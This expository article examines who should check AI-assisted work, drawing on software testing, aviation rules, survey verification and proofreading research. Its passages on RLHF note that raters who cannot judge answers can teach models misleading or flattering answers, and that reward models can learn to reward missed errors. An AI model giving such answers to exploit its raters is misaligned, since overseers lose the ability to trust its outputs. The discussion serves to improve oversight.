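# When the same person produces and checks AI-assisted work

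## What self-review is and how a check is measured

In self-review, the person who produced a piece of work also checks it for errors. Writers, programmers and doctors have always done some of this. AI models have changed its scale, because one person can now use a model to produce a long document in minutes and be the only one who reads it before it goes out.

Suppose an analyst at a housing charity needs a report on rent arrears in three cities. The analyst asks an AI model for a draft, rewrites the introduction, cuts a section, reads the whole report once and signs it. The analyst is the report's maker, the person who produced it, whether alone or by directing an AI model. The analyst is also its checker, the person or model that looks for errors before anyone uses the work.

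The value of that last reading depends on how the analyst does it. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who get the same model-written brief, with figures from three companies' filings. One reads the draft against the filings, finds two wrong figures, fixes them and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. Both reviewed their own work, but only the first compared it with anything outside the draft. Lijo defines a defect as anything the person who set the task would send back, and calls defects that get past the worker "escaped defects".

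### Three ways self-review can fail

A maker knows what the work should say and may read that instead of the words on the page. Suppose the charity's analyst asked for arrears per household and the model supplied arrears per tenant. The analyst, who has had households in mind since the first prompt, can miss an error that a newcomer might well notice. Psychologists have tested this effect by having people proofread familiar text. With an AI draft, though, the analyst knows the request well but did not choose the sentences, and so may read them with fresher eyes than an author would.

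A maker also has a stake in the work. The analyst has spent an afternoon on the report, wants it finished, and will have to fix any errors the final check finds. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check emissions figures, labelled as AI suggestions, against tables from company reports. Participants who had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions and accepted more wrong ones. People who liked AI missed more errors than sceptics did. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference. The participants were checking what they believed was AI output and hadn't helped make it, so the study is only indirect evidence about a maker's stake. Still, someone who chose to use a model and must fix its errors resembles both groups that missed more.

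The remaining failure is that a checker who can already see a proposed answer tends to accept it, even if someone else produced it. Beck and colleagues take their explanation from survey research, where clerks verify codes that someone else has assigned to people's responses. Clerks save effort, rely on shortcuts, and are lenient with sources they like. They also expect the codes to follow some logic, which makes random mistakes harder to notice. When the proposed answer comes from a machine, the tendency to accept it with less checking than it needs is called automation bias.

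Lijo produced something similar in an AI model that reviewed another model's briefs. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true error rate. This isn't direct evidence about people, but the errors clearly got through because the reviewer checked less.

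It helps to distinguish a checker's prior idea of what the report should say, their stake in it, and their exposure to the draft, because a remedy for one can leave the others unchanged. A colleague who never saw the prompt has no prior idea of what the report was meant to say and may have no stake in it, but still sees the draft. An analyst who puts the report away for a week may forget some of the wording but still want it to be right.

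### Counting what a check finds

The detection rate is the share of the errors present that a checker finds. The rest are misses. Researchers need to know where the errors are to calculate it, so they often plant them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through a set of AI reviewers. The best system had a detection rate of 71%, and the worst had a rate of 30%.

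A false alarm is a correct item that the checker marks as wrong. Litvak did not count these, so we cannot tell from the 71% how much sound text the best system also flagged. This matters because a checker that rejects everything detects every error, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out. In a less extreme case, reported in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers found errors at a higher rate than any other arrangement in the experiment, yet accuracy did not improve significantly. The model also rejected 35% of the answers that were already right, and it needed 6.6 rejections for every useful repair, compared with 2.3 for a reviewer from a different model family.

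Overall accuracy, the share of all items that the checker judges correctly, is a poor substitute for these two numbers. Suppose 1,000 items contain 50 errors. A checker who approves every item scores 95% without finding any errors. A second checker finds 35 of the errors and raises 15 false alarms, while a third finds only 20 but raises no false alarms. Both make 30 mistakes and score 97%, but their detection rates are 70% and 40%.

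Seeing a model's answers can leave raters' overall accuracy almost unchanged while lowering it on the items the model gets wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Committees of three voted on each item. They were right 62.5% of the time without help, and 61.7% when members saw three candidate answers from a model. But on the items the model got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%.

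Out of every 1,000 items, the model got about 347 wrong. Unaided committees got 127 of those right and assisted committees got 71, which is 56 fewer. On the other 653 items, where the model was right, assisted committees got about 48 more right than unaided ones. The two changes nearly cancel, so an organisation that tracked only accuracy would have seen a dip of under one point. It would have missed the drop of over two-fifths in correct answers on the items the model got wrong. Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies and cannot show that they assigned people at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

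A check is independent if the checker works without seeing the first person's or the model's answer, and dependent if the checker sees the proposed answer and accepts or corrects it. Self-review is nearly always dependent because the person checking the draft has already seen it. The analyst could come closer to an independent check by closing the report and working out the arrears again from the raw data. Even then, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, remark that repeating one's own calculation exactly deserves less trust than a different calculation by a colleague.

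### What a second check adds

How much less trust is a question about correlated misses, the tendency of two checkers to overlook the same errors. Give each checker a column of numbers, with a 1 for every error missed and a 0 for every error found. The averages of the two columns are the miss rates, m1 and m2. Let r be the correlation between the columns. Then the chance that both checkers miss an error is

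P(both miss) = m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1−m1)·m2(1−m2))

The product m1·m2 is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the term with r adds the overlap from shared weaknesses. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation. The share that both miss, minus m1·m2, is the covariance of the two columns, and the square root is the product of their standard deviations. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the formula for pairs of AI models that accept the same false claim, but it is not specific to models.

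Go back to the 1,000 items with 50 errors, and let each checker miss 30% of the errors. One checker alone leaves 15 behind. Assuming that an error escapes only if both checkers miss it, two leave the following:

| Correlation r | Share of errors both miss | Errors that escape, of 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9% | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 9.75 |
| 1 | 30% | 15 |

At r = 1, the second check catches none of the errors that the first one missed. At r = 0.5, it catches some of them, but a checker who misses 30% of errors in general misses 65% of these.

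Nuclear engineers have long made the same adjustment. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a method for estimating how often plant operators fail, grades the dependence between two human actions from zero to complete and sets "high" dependence at 50%. When both miss rates are equal, that percentage is the same quantity as r. But the 50% should not be treated as a finding. Yang and Park (2026) note in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the original values had no documented technical basis and that the field has used them unchanged for over four decades.

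A person who rereads their work immediately tends towards the bottom row of the table, because their knowledge, their assumptions and the text are the same at both readings. A second pass can catch an error caused by a lapse of attention, so r need not be exactly 1, but it will not catch an error that the person believes to be correct. Yang and Park found a faint hint of this among students running a simulated reactor. For two pairs of consecutive steps that matched in screen area, procedure page and type of task, everyone who failed the earlier step also failed the later one. However, this result rests on only three failures in total, and running a reactor is a different task from proofreading.

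Errors that are hard for everyone also raise r, even between strangers. Suppose half of the 50 errors are easy, so that each checker misses 10% of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 50%. The average miss rate is still 30%, but two people working separately will both miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones. That leaves 6.5 errors undetected, instead of the 4.5 expected if r were 0. Littlewood and colleagues proved that if some errors are harder to find than others, two applications of the same method always leave more behind than independence predicts. An independent check, meaning one made without seeing the first answer, therefore does not guarantee r = 0.

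Littlewood and colleagues used data from students who looked for planted faults in two railway-signalling programs that the students had not written. Some read the code and others ran tests. A single reader missed 42.6% of the faults on average. From the miss rates for each fault, the researchers calculated that two readers would both miss 24.4% of the faults, compared with about 18% if their misses were independent. The difference corresponds to an r of roughly 0.26, which comes entirely from some faults being harder to find than others. A reader and a tester would both miss only 18.9%, slightly less than if that pair's misses were independent, because several faults that readers tended to miss were easy for testers to find.

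Other studies show which errors are hard to catch. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of the errors that broke one of the task's definitions. In Litvak's test, the AI reviewers together caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Omissions are hard to catch when reading line by line because there is nothing on the page to notice.

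Choosing a second checker therefore means balancing a low miss rate against a low correlation, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that improving one can worsen the other. In the worked example, a stranger with r = 0 does better than an equally skilled checker with r = 0.5, and would still do better with any miss rate below 65%. A fairly poor checker who thinks differently from the maker can therefore be more useful than a good one who thinks like the maker. More checkers also mean more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 2% of the 950 correct items, one checker sends back 19 of them, and two whose false alarms are unrelated send back nearly 38.

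### Where maker and checker coincide in AI work

Developers train many AI models on people's judgements of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters are the people who judge answers to train or evaluate a model, often by picking the better of two. A rater who also writes the prompt is both maker and checker. This rater knows what the question was supposed to mean and may read that meaning into an answer that missed it.

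Raters cannot read every answer that a model produces in training, so developers train a reward model on raters' choices to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model can learn to reward errors that the raters missed, even though no person is reviewing their own work at this point. Shi and colleagues warn that if AI assistance leads people to repeat a model's errors, human-reviewed feedback may still reward those errors. Developers also often build the reward model from the same base model as the one it scores, so the model that produces the answers and the model that checks them are closely related.

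A red-teamer tries to make a model misbehave in order to find its faults, and in many projects also decides whether each attack worked. A red-teamer whose pay or reputation depends on successful attacks has a reason to count a harmless reply as a fault, which is a false alarm. The analyst with the housing report was more likely to make the opposite error, a miss.

A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a model and is responsible for the result. The analyst is a one-person deployer. In a larger organisation, a department can be both deployer and reviewer even if no single employee is both. For example, the department that brought in the model and promised savings from it may also review its output and decide which errors to report. Its reviewers may never have seen a prompt, but they share the department's interest in delivering those savings.

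## Four views on who should check the work

Software engineers, aviation regulators, survey methodologists and AI researchers have reached four different answers about who should check work before anyone relies on it. Only the AI researchers had AI models in mind from the start, so the other three answers need some adjusting to fit the housing analyst, who directed a model and then reviewed its draft.

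### Keep the maker and the checker apart

In his 1979 textbook *The Art of Software Testing*, Glenford Myers told programmers to avoid testing their own programs. Myers, Badgett and Sandler (2012) repeat the advice in the third edition. They compare the programmer to a writer proofreading their own work, who reads what they meant to say and doesn't want to find errors.

Unlike proofreading, testing requires programmers to try to make their own work fail, which is hard. Myers and colleagues define testing as running a program to find errors, because people who try to show that a program works tend to pick inputs that are unlikely to break it. They compare trying to break a program after weeks of building it to stripping wallpaper you hung yourself. Fear of what a manager or client will say about the errors makes this even harder.

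Those are all problems of attitude or attention, but trying harder doesn't help with a misread specification. Suppose a client asks for a list in ascending order and the programmer thinks they want descending order. The programmer will write both the program and the test that way, so the program will pass and the programmer will have no reason to doubt the result. An analyst who misunderstands the charity's definition of arrears is in the same position, except that the misunderstanding also goes into the prompt and from there into the draft.

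Myers and colleagues extend the principle to whole organisations. A company can easily measure whether a project met its deadline and budget, but not how reliable the program is. Managers whose success depends on meeting the deadline and budget will see thorough testing as a threat to both. Myers and colleagues therefore recommend that an outside party do the testing, which they consider more economical.

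People who quote the principle tend to leave out its limits. Myers and colleagues say only that other people test a program more effectively, and they think the original programmer is better placed to fix an error once someone has found it. They also include the programmer in code inspections, where the programmer explains the program aloud, statement by statement, to about three other people. They expect the programmer to spot many of the errors this way, so people can apparently check their own work well if they have to explain it to others. Lecture slides from the University of Auckland (2015) contain a similar objection to the proofreading comparison: don't good writers revise their work several times before showing it to anyone? The comparison supports adding a second reader, but it gives little reason to skip the writer's own review.

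For US airlines, section 121.371 of the federal aviation rules (eCFR, *Required inspection personnel*) bars anyone from carrying out a required inspection of their own work. Under the neighbouring sections (eCFR, *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations*), each airline draws up its own list of jobs that need such an inspection. The list can leave out routine jobs, but it must include any job that could endanger the aircraft if a mechanic did it badly or used the wrong parts.

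The rules also protect the inspector from pressure. Inspectors work under an inspection unit, and only that unit's supervisors, or a manager responsible for both inspection and maintenance, may overrule them. The law deals with the maker's knowledge by bringing in another person, and with the maker's stake by giving that person a separate chain of command. But one senior manager can still be responsible for both functions, and deadlines and budgets could sway that manager as much as anyone in software.

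Another rule in the same group guards against correlated errors in twin-engined aircraft that fly long routes far from an airport. An airline may not service two substantially similar critical systems during one visit if bad work could make them fail. If it can't avoid this, it must give each system to a different technician or have a second qualified person directly supervise the one technician. Either way, the systems must then be tested. Presumably the reasoning is that someone who fits a part wrongly on the left engine will fit it wrongly on the right one too. The regulators accept direct supervision in place of a second technician here, but they don't accept that substitution for required inspections.

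### Let the maker check first

Watts Humphrey worked at IBM before joining the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. He led the development of the Personal Software Process (PSP), a set of routines programmers use to plan, measure and review their own work. In an article for the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Humphrey tells programmers that they cause the defects in their products and are the only people who can prevent them. He then writes, "You are also the best person to find and fix them," which contradicts Myers almost word for word.

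Part of Humphrey's case is that other people check the work too late and have too many defects to catch. A program with one defect per thousand lines has about one defect in every 30 pages of code. To get down to ten defects per million lines, inspectors could overlook only one defect in every 3,000 pages. Humphrey cannot imagine anyone doing that, and concludes that the author has to remove defects before handing over the code.

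Humphrey also found that programmers readily agreed that other people make a lot of mistakes, but did not believe it of themselves until they had recorded their own. After that, they were willing to change how they worked. If a colleague finds the errors and quietly fixes them, the programmer doesn't get that evidence to learn from.

Makers also know what each part of the work is for. Myers sees this knowledge as a disadvantage, because it lets them read what they meant instead of what is there. But a reader who doesn't know what a line of code is supposed to do often can't tell that it is wrong. The analyst knows the charity wanted arrears per household, while a colleague who sees a clean table of arrears per tenant may see nothing wrong.

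Humphrey has a thorough review in mind. The Software Engineering Institute (2005) has programmers design the program, review the design, write the code, and review the code before they compile and test it. Compiling turns the code into something a computer can run and automatically exposes some errors, so programmers first have to look for defects without that help. In the Dr. Dobb's article, Humphrey recommends spending at least half as long on reviewing as on producing, and reading about 100 lines of code an hour. At that rate, a 300-line module would take about three hours. Humphrey complains that programmers commonly spend 10 or 15 minutes reviewing a module of several hundred lines.

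Alan Koch makes the same condition explicit in *Personal Quality Management*, published in Methods & Tools. He says the PSP disproves the popular belief that engineers can't review their own code, "if the reviews are done correctly". That condition could make the claim impossible to refute, since a defender can always blame a missed error on a poor review. The PSP avoids this problem by fixing the steps and reading rates in advance, so an outsider can see whether someone followed them.

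Humphrey and Myers also disagree about the effect of the maker's stake in the work. Myers thinks pride in their work makes programmers reluctant to see its faults. *Finding Defects*, a chapter of an introductory textbook on the PSP, says the engineer's personal commitment to quality matters most to how good a program is, because committed engineers take more care. Both could be right about different people, or about the same person at different times.

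Humphrey has a weaker answer to misread specifications. In *PSP(SM)*, Humphrey (2005) tells programmers to review the requirements and designs they work from as well as their own code. This gives them another chance to notice a misunderstanding, but they may well misread the same sentence twice. Humphrey also wanted a team inspection after the personal review.

The argument that people learn from checking their own work is weaker when a model writes the draft. Programmers who record their defects learn about their own habits. An analyst who records a model's errors learns where that model tends to go wrong, which is useful until the supplier replaces the model. The analyst learns about their own habits only from errors in the request.

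### Worry about the draft more than its author

Survey researchers came to the problem through clerical work. When one clerk checks another's codes with those codes in view, they call it dependent verification. Beck and colleagues take from this research several reasons why people accept wrong answers. Only one of them, leniency towards a liked source, depends on where the answer came from, and the person who produced the answer may well be more lenient than someone else. The other reasons, such as saving effort, would affect anyone looking at a proposed answer.

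Beck and colleagues do not compare people who check their own drafts with people who check someone else's. The claim that authorship matters less than having the draft in view is a natural extension of their argument. If it is right, the usual remedy of passing the draft to a colleague leaves most of the problem unsolved.

First impressions might cause this. Beck and colleagues suggest that people judge how reliable a source is from the first few items, when their attention is greatest, and check the rest accordingly. If the analyst's colleague checks three figures on the first page of the report and finds them correct, the colleague may then skim the table on page nine, as the analyst did.

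Such a second reading can also create false confidence. Suppose a model labels a customer's complaint as being about billing, and five annotators each see the label and accept it. The record would show perfect agreement even if the label were wrong and all five had gone along with it. Beck and colleagues therefore warn that studies may overestimate quality when they measure it by agreement between annotators.

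On this view, the remedy is an independent check. In clinical trials, two statistical programmers often write the same analysis separately from the same written plan and then compare the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one programmer has made a mistake. But if both misread the plan in the same way, the outputs match and the comparison misses the error.

Having a second person do the whole job separately may take as much time as the model saved. It also suits calculations better than writing. A colleague could calculate arrears in three cities without opening the report and then compare the totals. But two people who separately write an introduction will produce different text, and comparing the two versions will not show which one contains an error.

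### Share the checking with models

Everyone so far has assumed that someone in the right position could find the error, but researchers at Google DeepMind doubt that this will stay true. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) argue for amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI systems, even those that do a task better than any human expert. They avoid the more common term, "scalable oversight", because it can also mean just checking more items.

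One concern comes from RLHF, which works only if raters judge answers accurately. Raters who can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one teach the model to give misleading or flattering answers. Replacing the rater with a colleague or reviewing more slowly doesn't solve this if the reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognise the error.

Jain and colleagues describe two ways to divide the work. In rater assistance, a model helps a person judge an answer, for example by pointing out possible flaws or searching for evidence. In hybridization, people and a model rate separately, and a rule determines which rating to use for each item. For example, the model's rating could be used when its confidence is high, and the human rating otherwise.

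A made-up example shows why hybridization could do better than either party alone. Suppose a model rates 1,000 items. It is confident about 800 of them and gets 95% of those right, but it gets 60% of the other 200 right. People get 75% of each group right. The model alone is right 880 times and people alone 750 times. Using the model for the first group and people for the second gives 760 + 150 = 910. The gain depends on people doing better than the model where the model is unsure. If people also got 60% of the second group right, the total would be 880, the same as for the model alone.

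Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that when AI evaluates AI, the result isn't checked against anything outside the models. If training has given a model a consistent error, the model will repeat it however often anyone asks. This is a particular problem for hybridization. Jain and colleagues run their fact-checking model 50 times on a sentence and measure confidence as the share of valid runs that give the most common verdict. An error that appears in every run would count as a confident answer, and no person would see it.

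The fact-checking model does search the web, so it isn't relying only on what it learned in training. Liu and colleagues answer this sort of defence by arguing that sources can confirm a cited fact but not the reasoning a model builds on it. They propose that people inspect and endorse written records of that reasoning, which later users could reuse. But this again relies on people being able to judge the reasoning, which the case for amplified oversight calls into question.

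### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement comes from people talking about different activities. Myers's principle is about running a program on chosen inputs, while Humphrey's personal reviews happen before anyone runs it. But Myers and colleagues also consider programmers who read their own code alone less effective than a group inspection, so a dispute remains, mostly about how much a maker's own check is worth. This matters most when nobody else will check the work. Five points divide the four views, and evidence could bear on each.

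| Disputed point | Which result would favour which view |
| --- | --- |
| Does making a thing lower detection of its errors? | If makers miss more errors than equally skilled strangers, that favours separate roles. If they miss no more, it favours letting the maker check first. If seeing the draft matters far more than having made it, it favours the dependent-verification view. |
| Do people judge a machine's draft or adopt it? | If people get more items wrong after seeing a wrong draft than they would unaided, that favours the dependent-verification view. If they correct it reliably, it favours letting the person who used the model check its draft. |
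| When does a second reader add anything? | If a second reader finds many new errors even with the draft in view, that favours separate roles. If this happens only when the reader works without the draft, it favours the dependent-verification view. |
| Do models err differently from people? | If models catch errors that people miss, and the reverse, that favours sharing the work with models. If both miss the same errors, it counts against sharing. |
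| Can method replace a second person? | If one person with a strict method finds as many errors as two people do, that favours letting the maker check. If a gap remains, it favours separate roles. |

The effect of authorship is hard to isolate. A fair test gives the same text to its maker and to a stranger, but some of its errors are there because the maker believes they are correct. A researcher could show makers the same errors in someone else's work to find out whether they overlook them or don't know they are errors. The answer affects the remedy, because a rest or a checklist may help someone who overlooked an error, but someone who holds a false belief needs a colleague or an outside source.

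If people do adopt a machine's draft, this would weaken only part of the case for amplified oversight. Rater assistance would be less reliable because it shows a model's suggestions to the person who is supposed to judge, but hybridization would be unaffected because the human raters never see the model's rating. The case for separate roles would also be weaker wherever the second person receives the same draft as the first.

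Studies of second readers need to compare them with the first reader given the same amount of extra time. If another hour of the analyst's own checking finds as many errors as an hour of a colleague's, the colleague's only contribution is the extra time. The two should also use the same method. Humphrey's reviews are slow, so it would be unfair to compare three careful hours by the maker with a colleague's 20-minute skim.

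A model that checks a report should be compared with both the analyst and the model that helped write it. It may make quite different errors from the analyst but share the writing model's weaknesses. In that case, it could check the analyst's own paragraphs well and the rest poorly.

Even people who want separate roles believe that method helps. The first testing principle in Myers and colleagues is to write down the expected result before running a test, because otherwise a plausible wrong result will pass for a right one. One person can do this alone, and it is close to what the dependent-verification view recommends, since the checker commits to an answer before seeing the one being checked. On that view, this method should work better than a checklist applied with the draft open. It still won't catch a misread specification, because the expected result will contain the same misreading.

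## Whether people miss more errors in their own writing and reasoning

Few psychologists have tested Myers and colleagues' assumption that writers overlook the errors in their own text. Researchers who test it usually ask people to write an essay, then plant errors in it and compare how many the writer and a stranger find. An early experiment found that writers did much worse, but larger ones since then have found almost no difference. There is better evidence that people are too easy on their own arguments, though this may be because they agree with the conclusion rather than because they wrote the argument.

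### An experiment with student essays

In 1993, the psychologists Daneman and Stainton gave students 30 minutes to write an essay about student life. Twenty minutes later, each student proofread an essay to which the researchers had added 24 errors. Half were misspellings and half were real words in the wrong place, such as "like" for "life". Ten students proofread their own essays, ten proofread another student's essay that they had never seen, and ten proofread another student's essay after reading a clean copy of it three times. All of them knew the researchers had added errors.

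Burgoyne (2019), in *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise*, reports that the writers' error-detection rate was 20 percentage points below that of students who had read a clean copy of the essay, and that those students did 7 points better than students new to it. Burgoyne's comparisons with newer data imply that the writers found about 70% of the 24 errors (about 17), students who had read a clean copy found about 90% (nearly 22), and students new to the essay found about 83% (20).

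Familiarity with someone else's essay helped, but writers did worst on their own essays, which they presumably knew best. Daneman and Stainton proposed that familiarity helps only up to a point, beyond which people stop looking closely at each word. Readers then use an occasional word as a reminder and fill in the rest from memory, so a writer who meant "life" can read "life" where the page has "like".

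If familiarity with the wording makes writers miss errors, they should do better once they have forgotten some of it. In a second experiment, Daneman and Stainton had writers wait two weeks before proofreading. These writers did as well as students who had familiarised themselves with someone else's essay. Daneman and Stainton concluded that the writers' problem was extreme familiarity, and that having written the text did no harm in itself. But with only 20 students in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

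### Familiarity with someone else's text

Other experiments also show that people proofread someone else's text better when they already know it. Levy (1983), in *Proofreading familiar text*, had people read clean copies of short passages several times and then proofread versions with misspellings such as "ahout" for "about". They worked faster than people who were new to the passages and found about 10% more of the errors. A follow-up by Levy and Begin, also called *Proofreading familiar text*, removed a possible flaw in the first experiments and again found gains in speed and accuracy. This may be because people who already understand a passage have more attention to spare for its letters and words.

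But people can find misspellings without really reading, by scanning for odd-looking strings of letters. In *Processing changes across reading encounters* (1986), Levy and three colleagues therefore used real words that didn't fit as the errors, swapping pairs such as "sale" and "sail" or "loved" and "unloved". Familiarity helped people find these errors too.

Levy's later work counts against the idea that people who know a text fill it in from memory. Levy, Di Persio and Hollingshead (1992), in *Fluent Rereading*, asked people to read the same text four or five times and cross out misspellings, which were different each time. They got faster with each reading, and their detection rate stayed the same or rose. Levy, Nicholls and Kohen (1993) found that schoolchildren, including poor readers, also read faster and caught more errors on later readings, and concluded that the children were reading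 the print thoroughly.

If five readings don't make people fill in text from memory, Daneman and Stainton's explanation depends on writing producing a stronger or different kind of familiarity than reading does. Some evidence supports this. People who compose their own text from a passage feel more familiar with the material than people who copy it out. Both groups then proofread faster, but only those who copied become more accurate. This fits the idea that people can be too familiar with a text to proofread it well, although a failure to improve is a much smaller effect than the 13-point drop in the 1993 experiment.

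In *Is Familiarity the All-Purpose Reading Tool?*, Saint-Aubin and Roy-Charland (2012) had 36 people write an essay, then read it and another participant's essay while looking for a particular letter. People missed fewer of the letters in their own essays. This is the opposite of what we would expect if writers were supplying the words from memory, although searching for a letter is not the same as proofreading.

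### A larger repeat of the experiment

Burgoyne repeated the 1993 experiment with some changes and tracked the students' eye movements. Students typed essays of about 500 words in 20 minutes. An experimenter corrected their mistakes, and a computer program added 10 misspellings and 10 wrong words. About 20 minutes after writing, 33 students proofread their own essay and 30 proofread someone else's. The writers found 88.6% of the errors and the strangers 83.3%. The 1993 difference was in the opposite direction, but this one narrowly missed statistical significance.

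The eye tracker showed that writers did skim more. Their eyes stopped 661 times on average, compared with 777 for strangers, and made longer jumps between stops. Among all the students, those whose eyes stopped more often tended to find more errors. The writers' knowledge of their essays presumably made up for the skimming.

A week later, 48 of the students came back and swapped roles. Those who now proofread their own week-old essays found 84.1% of the errors, while those with someone else's essay found 87.7%. The writers who waited a week also found fewer errors than those who had waited 20 minutes, who found 88.6%, which is the opposite of what we would expect if forgetting helps. The comparison is rough because these were different students, but the ones who waited a week had already practised on another essay, which should have helped them if it had any effect. The case for putting a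 draft away before proofreading it therefore rests mainly on the small experiment from 1993.

Burgoyne suspected that the students hadn't known their essays well enough to predict the words, because the instructions told them to write quickly and not worry about quality. A second experiment took 100 new students, in four groups of 25, and tried to make some of them overfamiliar with an essay. Half the students had five minutes to read an essay three times and memorise as much as they could before proofreading it. One group studied and proofread their own essay, and another group did the same with someone else's. The other half proofread without studying first.

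| Comparison | Own essay | Another person's essay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daneman and Stainton, after 20 minutes | about 70% | about 83% |
| Burgoyne, after about 20 minutes | 88.6% | 83.3% |
| Burgoyne, after one week | 84.1% | 87.7% |
| Burgoyne, new students who did not study the essay | 85.4% | 85.6% |
| Burgoyne, new students who studied the essay | 82.8% | 88.8% |

The two groups that studied differed by six points, which just missed statistical significance. Studying seemed to hurt writers slightly and help strangers slightly, as Daneman and Stainton would expect, but neither change was significant. It's also unclear whether studying made the writers more familiar with their essays, because writers who hadn't studied averaged 9.6 on a ten-question memory test, which left almost no room for improvement. Those who had studied averaged 9.8.

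The newer experiments were large enough to detect an effect as big as the original one, which Burgoyne estimates at about 0.99 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individual scores vary). The first had a 98% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and the second had a 96% chance when comparing two of its groups. But the second had only a 54% chance of detecting an effect half as big, so it could have missed a moderate disadvantage.

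Across all four comparisons, Burgoyne found that writers did worse than strangers by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, or about one percentage point. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.58 worse to 0.35 better, or roughly six points worse to four points better, which rules out an effect as large as the original. A researcher would need 4,298 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a difference of 0.11. The overall disadvantage depends on the students who memorised their essays. In the other three comparisons, writers did about half a point better than strangers on average.

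Chance seems the simplest explanation for why the 1993 writers did so badly. With ten people in each group, a difference between two groups has to be at least 0.94 standard deviations to reach statistical significance. Only very large differences meet that threshold, and those that do will tend to overstate the true effect. Another possible explanation is that the 1993 students knew their essays better, since they had ten more minutes to write. Their essays were probably not harder to proofread, because students new to an essay found about 83% of the errors in both studies.

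All of these proofreading experiments used planted errors. Burgoyne explains that if students' own mistakes had been left in, the essays would have differed in the number and kinds of errors, and nobody would have known which ones the students recognised as errors. The program also avoided word pairs that people often confuse, such as "their" and "there". These choices make the comparison fair, but they exclude errors that writers believe are correct. Myers and colleagues' case is strongest for such errors, including those that come from misreading a specification.

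### People's own arguments under someone else's name

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) studied the errors people miss in their own reasoning by showing them their own arguments as if someone else had written them. The method came from research on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that a researcher has swapped their choice for another.

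In an earlier study by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, people rated how far they agreed with moral statements, such as that it is wrong to do something that might harm the innocent. The researchers used sleight of hand to reverse some of the statements, so that people appeared to have agreed with the opposite, and then asked them to defend these positions. More than half of the participants often missed the switch and gave detailed arguments for the opposite of what they had said. Other researchers have found choice blindness when people judge faces, tastes and financial options. One could test raters the same way by swapping the model answer they preferred.

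Trouche and colleagues recruited 237 people online and gave them five short logic problems. For each one, people chose from five answers and wrote an argument for their choice. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and an answer and argument that supposedly came from another participant. They could keep their answer or change it.

On the fourth problem, the researchers presented each person's real answer and argument as another participant's, and told the person that they had given a different answer. This different answer was a common wrong one for people who had been right, and the right one for people who had been wrong. Anyone who stuck with the assigned answer was therefore rejecting an argument they had written a few minutes earlier.

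At the end, the researchers described the swap and asked people whether they had noticed it. In this experiment 53% said they had, as did 46% in a second one with 174 people. Trouche and colleagues left these people out of the main analysis, along with a few who had picked some other answer. Of those who remained, 56% rejected their own argument in the first experiment and 58% in the second. In both, they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones:

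| Experiment | Bad arguments rejected | Good arguments rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 42 of 64 (66%) | 18 of 44 (41%) |
| Second | 34 of 49 (69%) | 16 of 37 (43%) |

If we treat this as a check, the detection rate was about two-thirds, but the false-alarm rate was over 40%. In the first experiment, 42 people moved from a wrong answer to a right one and 18 moved the other way, which raised the number of right answers from 44 to 68 out of 108. However, everyone who had been wrong now saw the right answer, labelled as their own. Someone rereading a report doesn't normally have a correct version to compare it with, so these figures probably overstate how well people would spot flaws in their own arguments without help.

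The second experiment also tested whether people judge an argument well while they are writing it. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem, then wrote an argument for it and could change their answer. Those who later missed the swap changed 24% of their right answers and 20% of their wrong ones, so writing the argument didn't help them tell which answers were wrong. This also suggests that the later improvement didn't come merely from seeing the problem again.

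### What the exclusions change

The researchers had to exclude people who recognised their own argument, because those people weren't judging it as a stranger's. They excluded everyone who said they had noticed, though only 32% of these people in the first experiment and 40% in the second could identify the swapped problem. Many of them may not really have noticed, so we can be fairly confident that the people who remained thought the argument was someone else's.

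The people who missed the swap weren't typical of the whole group. In the first experiment, 64% of people who had solved the problem correctly noticed the swap, compared with 41% of those who had got it wrong. In the second, the figures were 61% and 30%. The analysis therefore over-represents people who had reasoned badly, and probably also those who had forgotten what they wrote or hadn't cared much about it. An analyst who has spent an afternoon on a report would be much more likely to recognise their own argument.

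The 56% and 58% therefore apply only to people who can be fooled in this way. But even assuming that everyone who noticed would have accepted their own argument, about 26% of all participants in the first experiment and 30% in the second rejected theirs. The exclusions make the size of the effect uncertain, but they don't account for all of it.

A more serious problem is that the swap both attributed the argument to a stranger and gave people a different answer to defend. Some may have rejected the argument just because it disagreed with what they took to be their own answer. That could explain much of the overall rejection rate, but it less easily explains why people rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, since loyalty to an answer should affect both equally.

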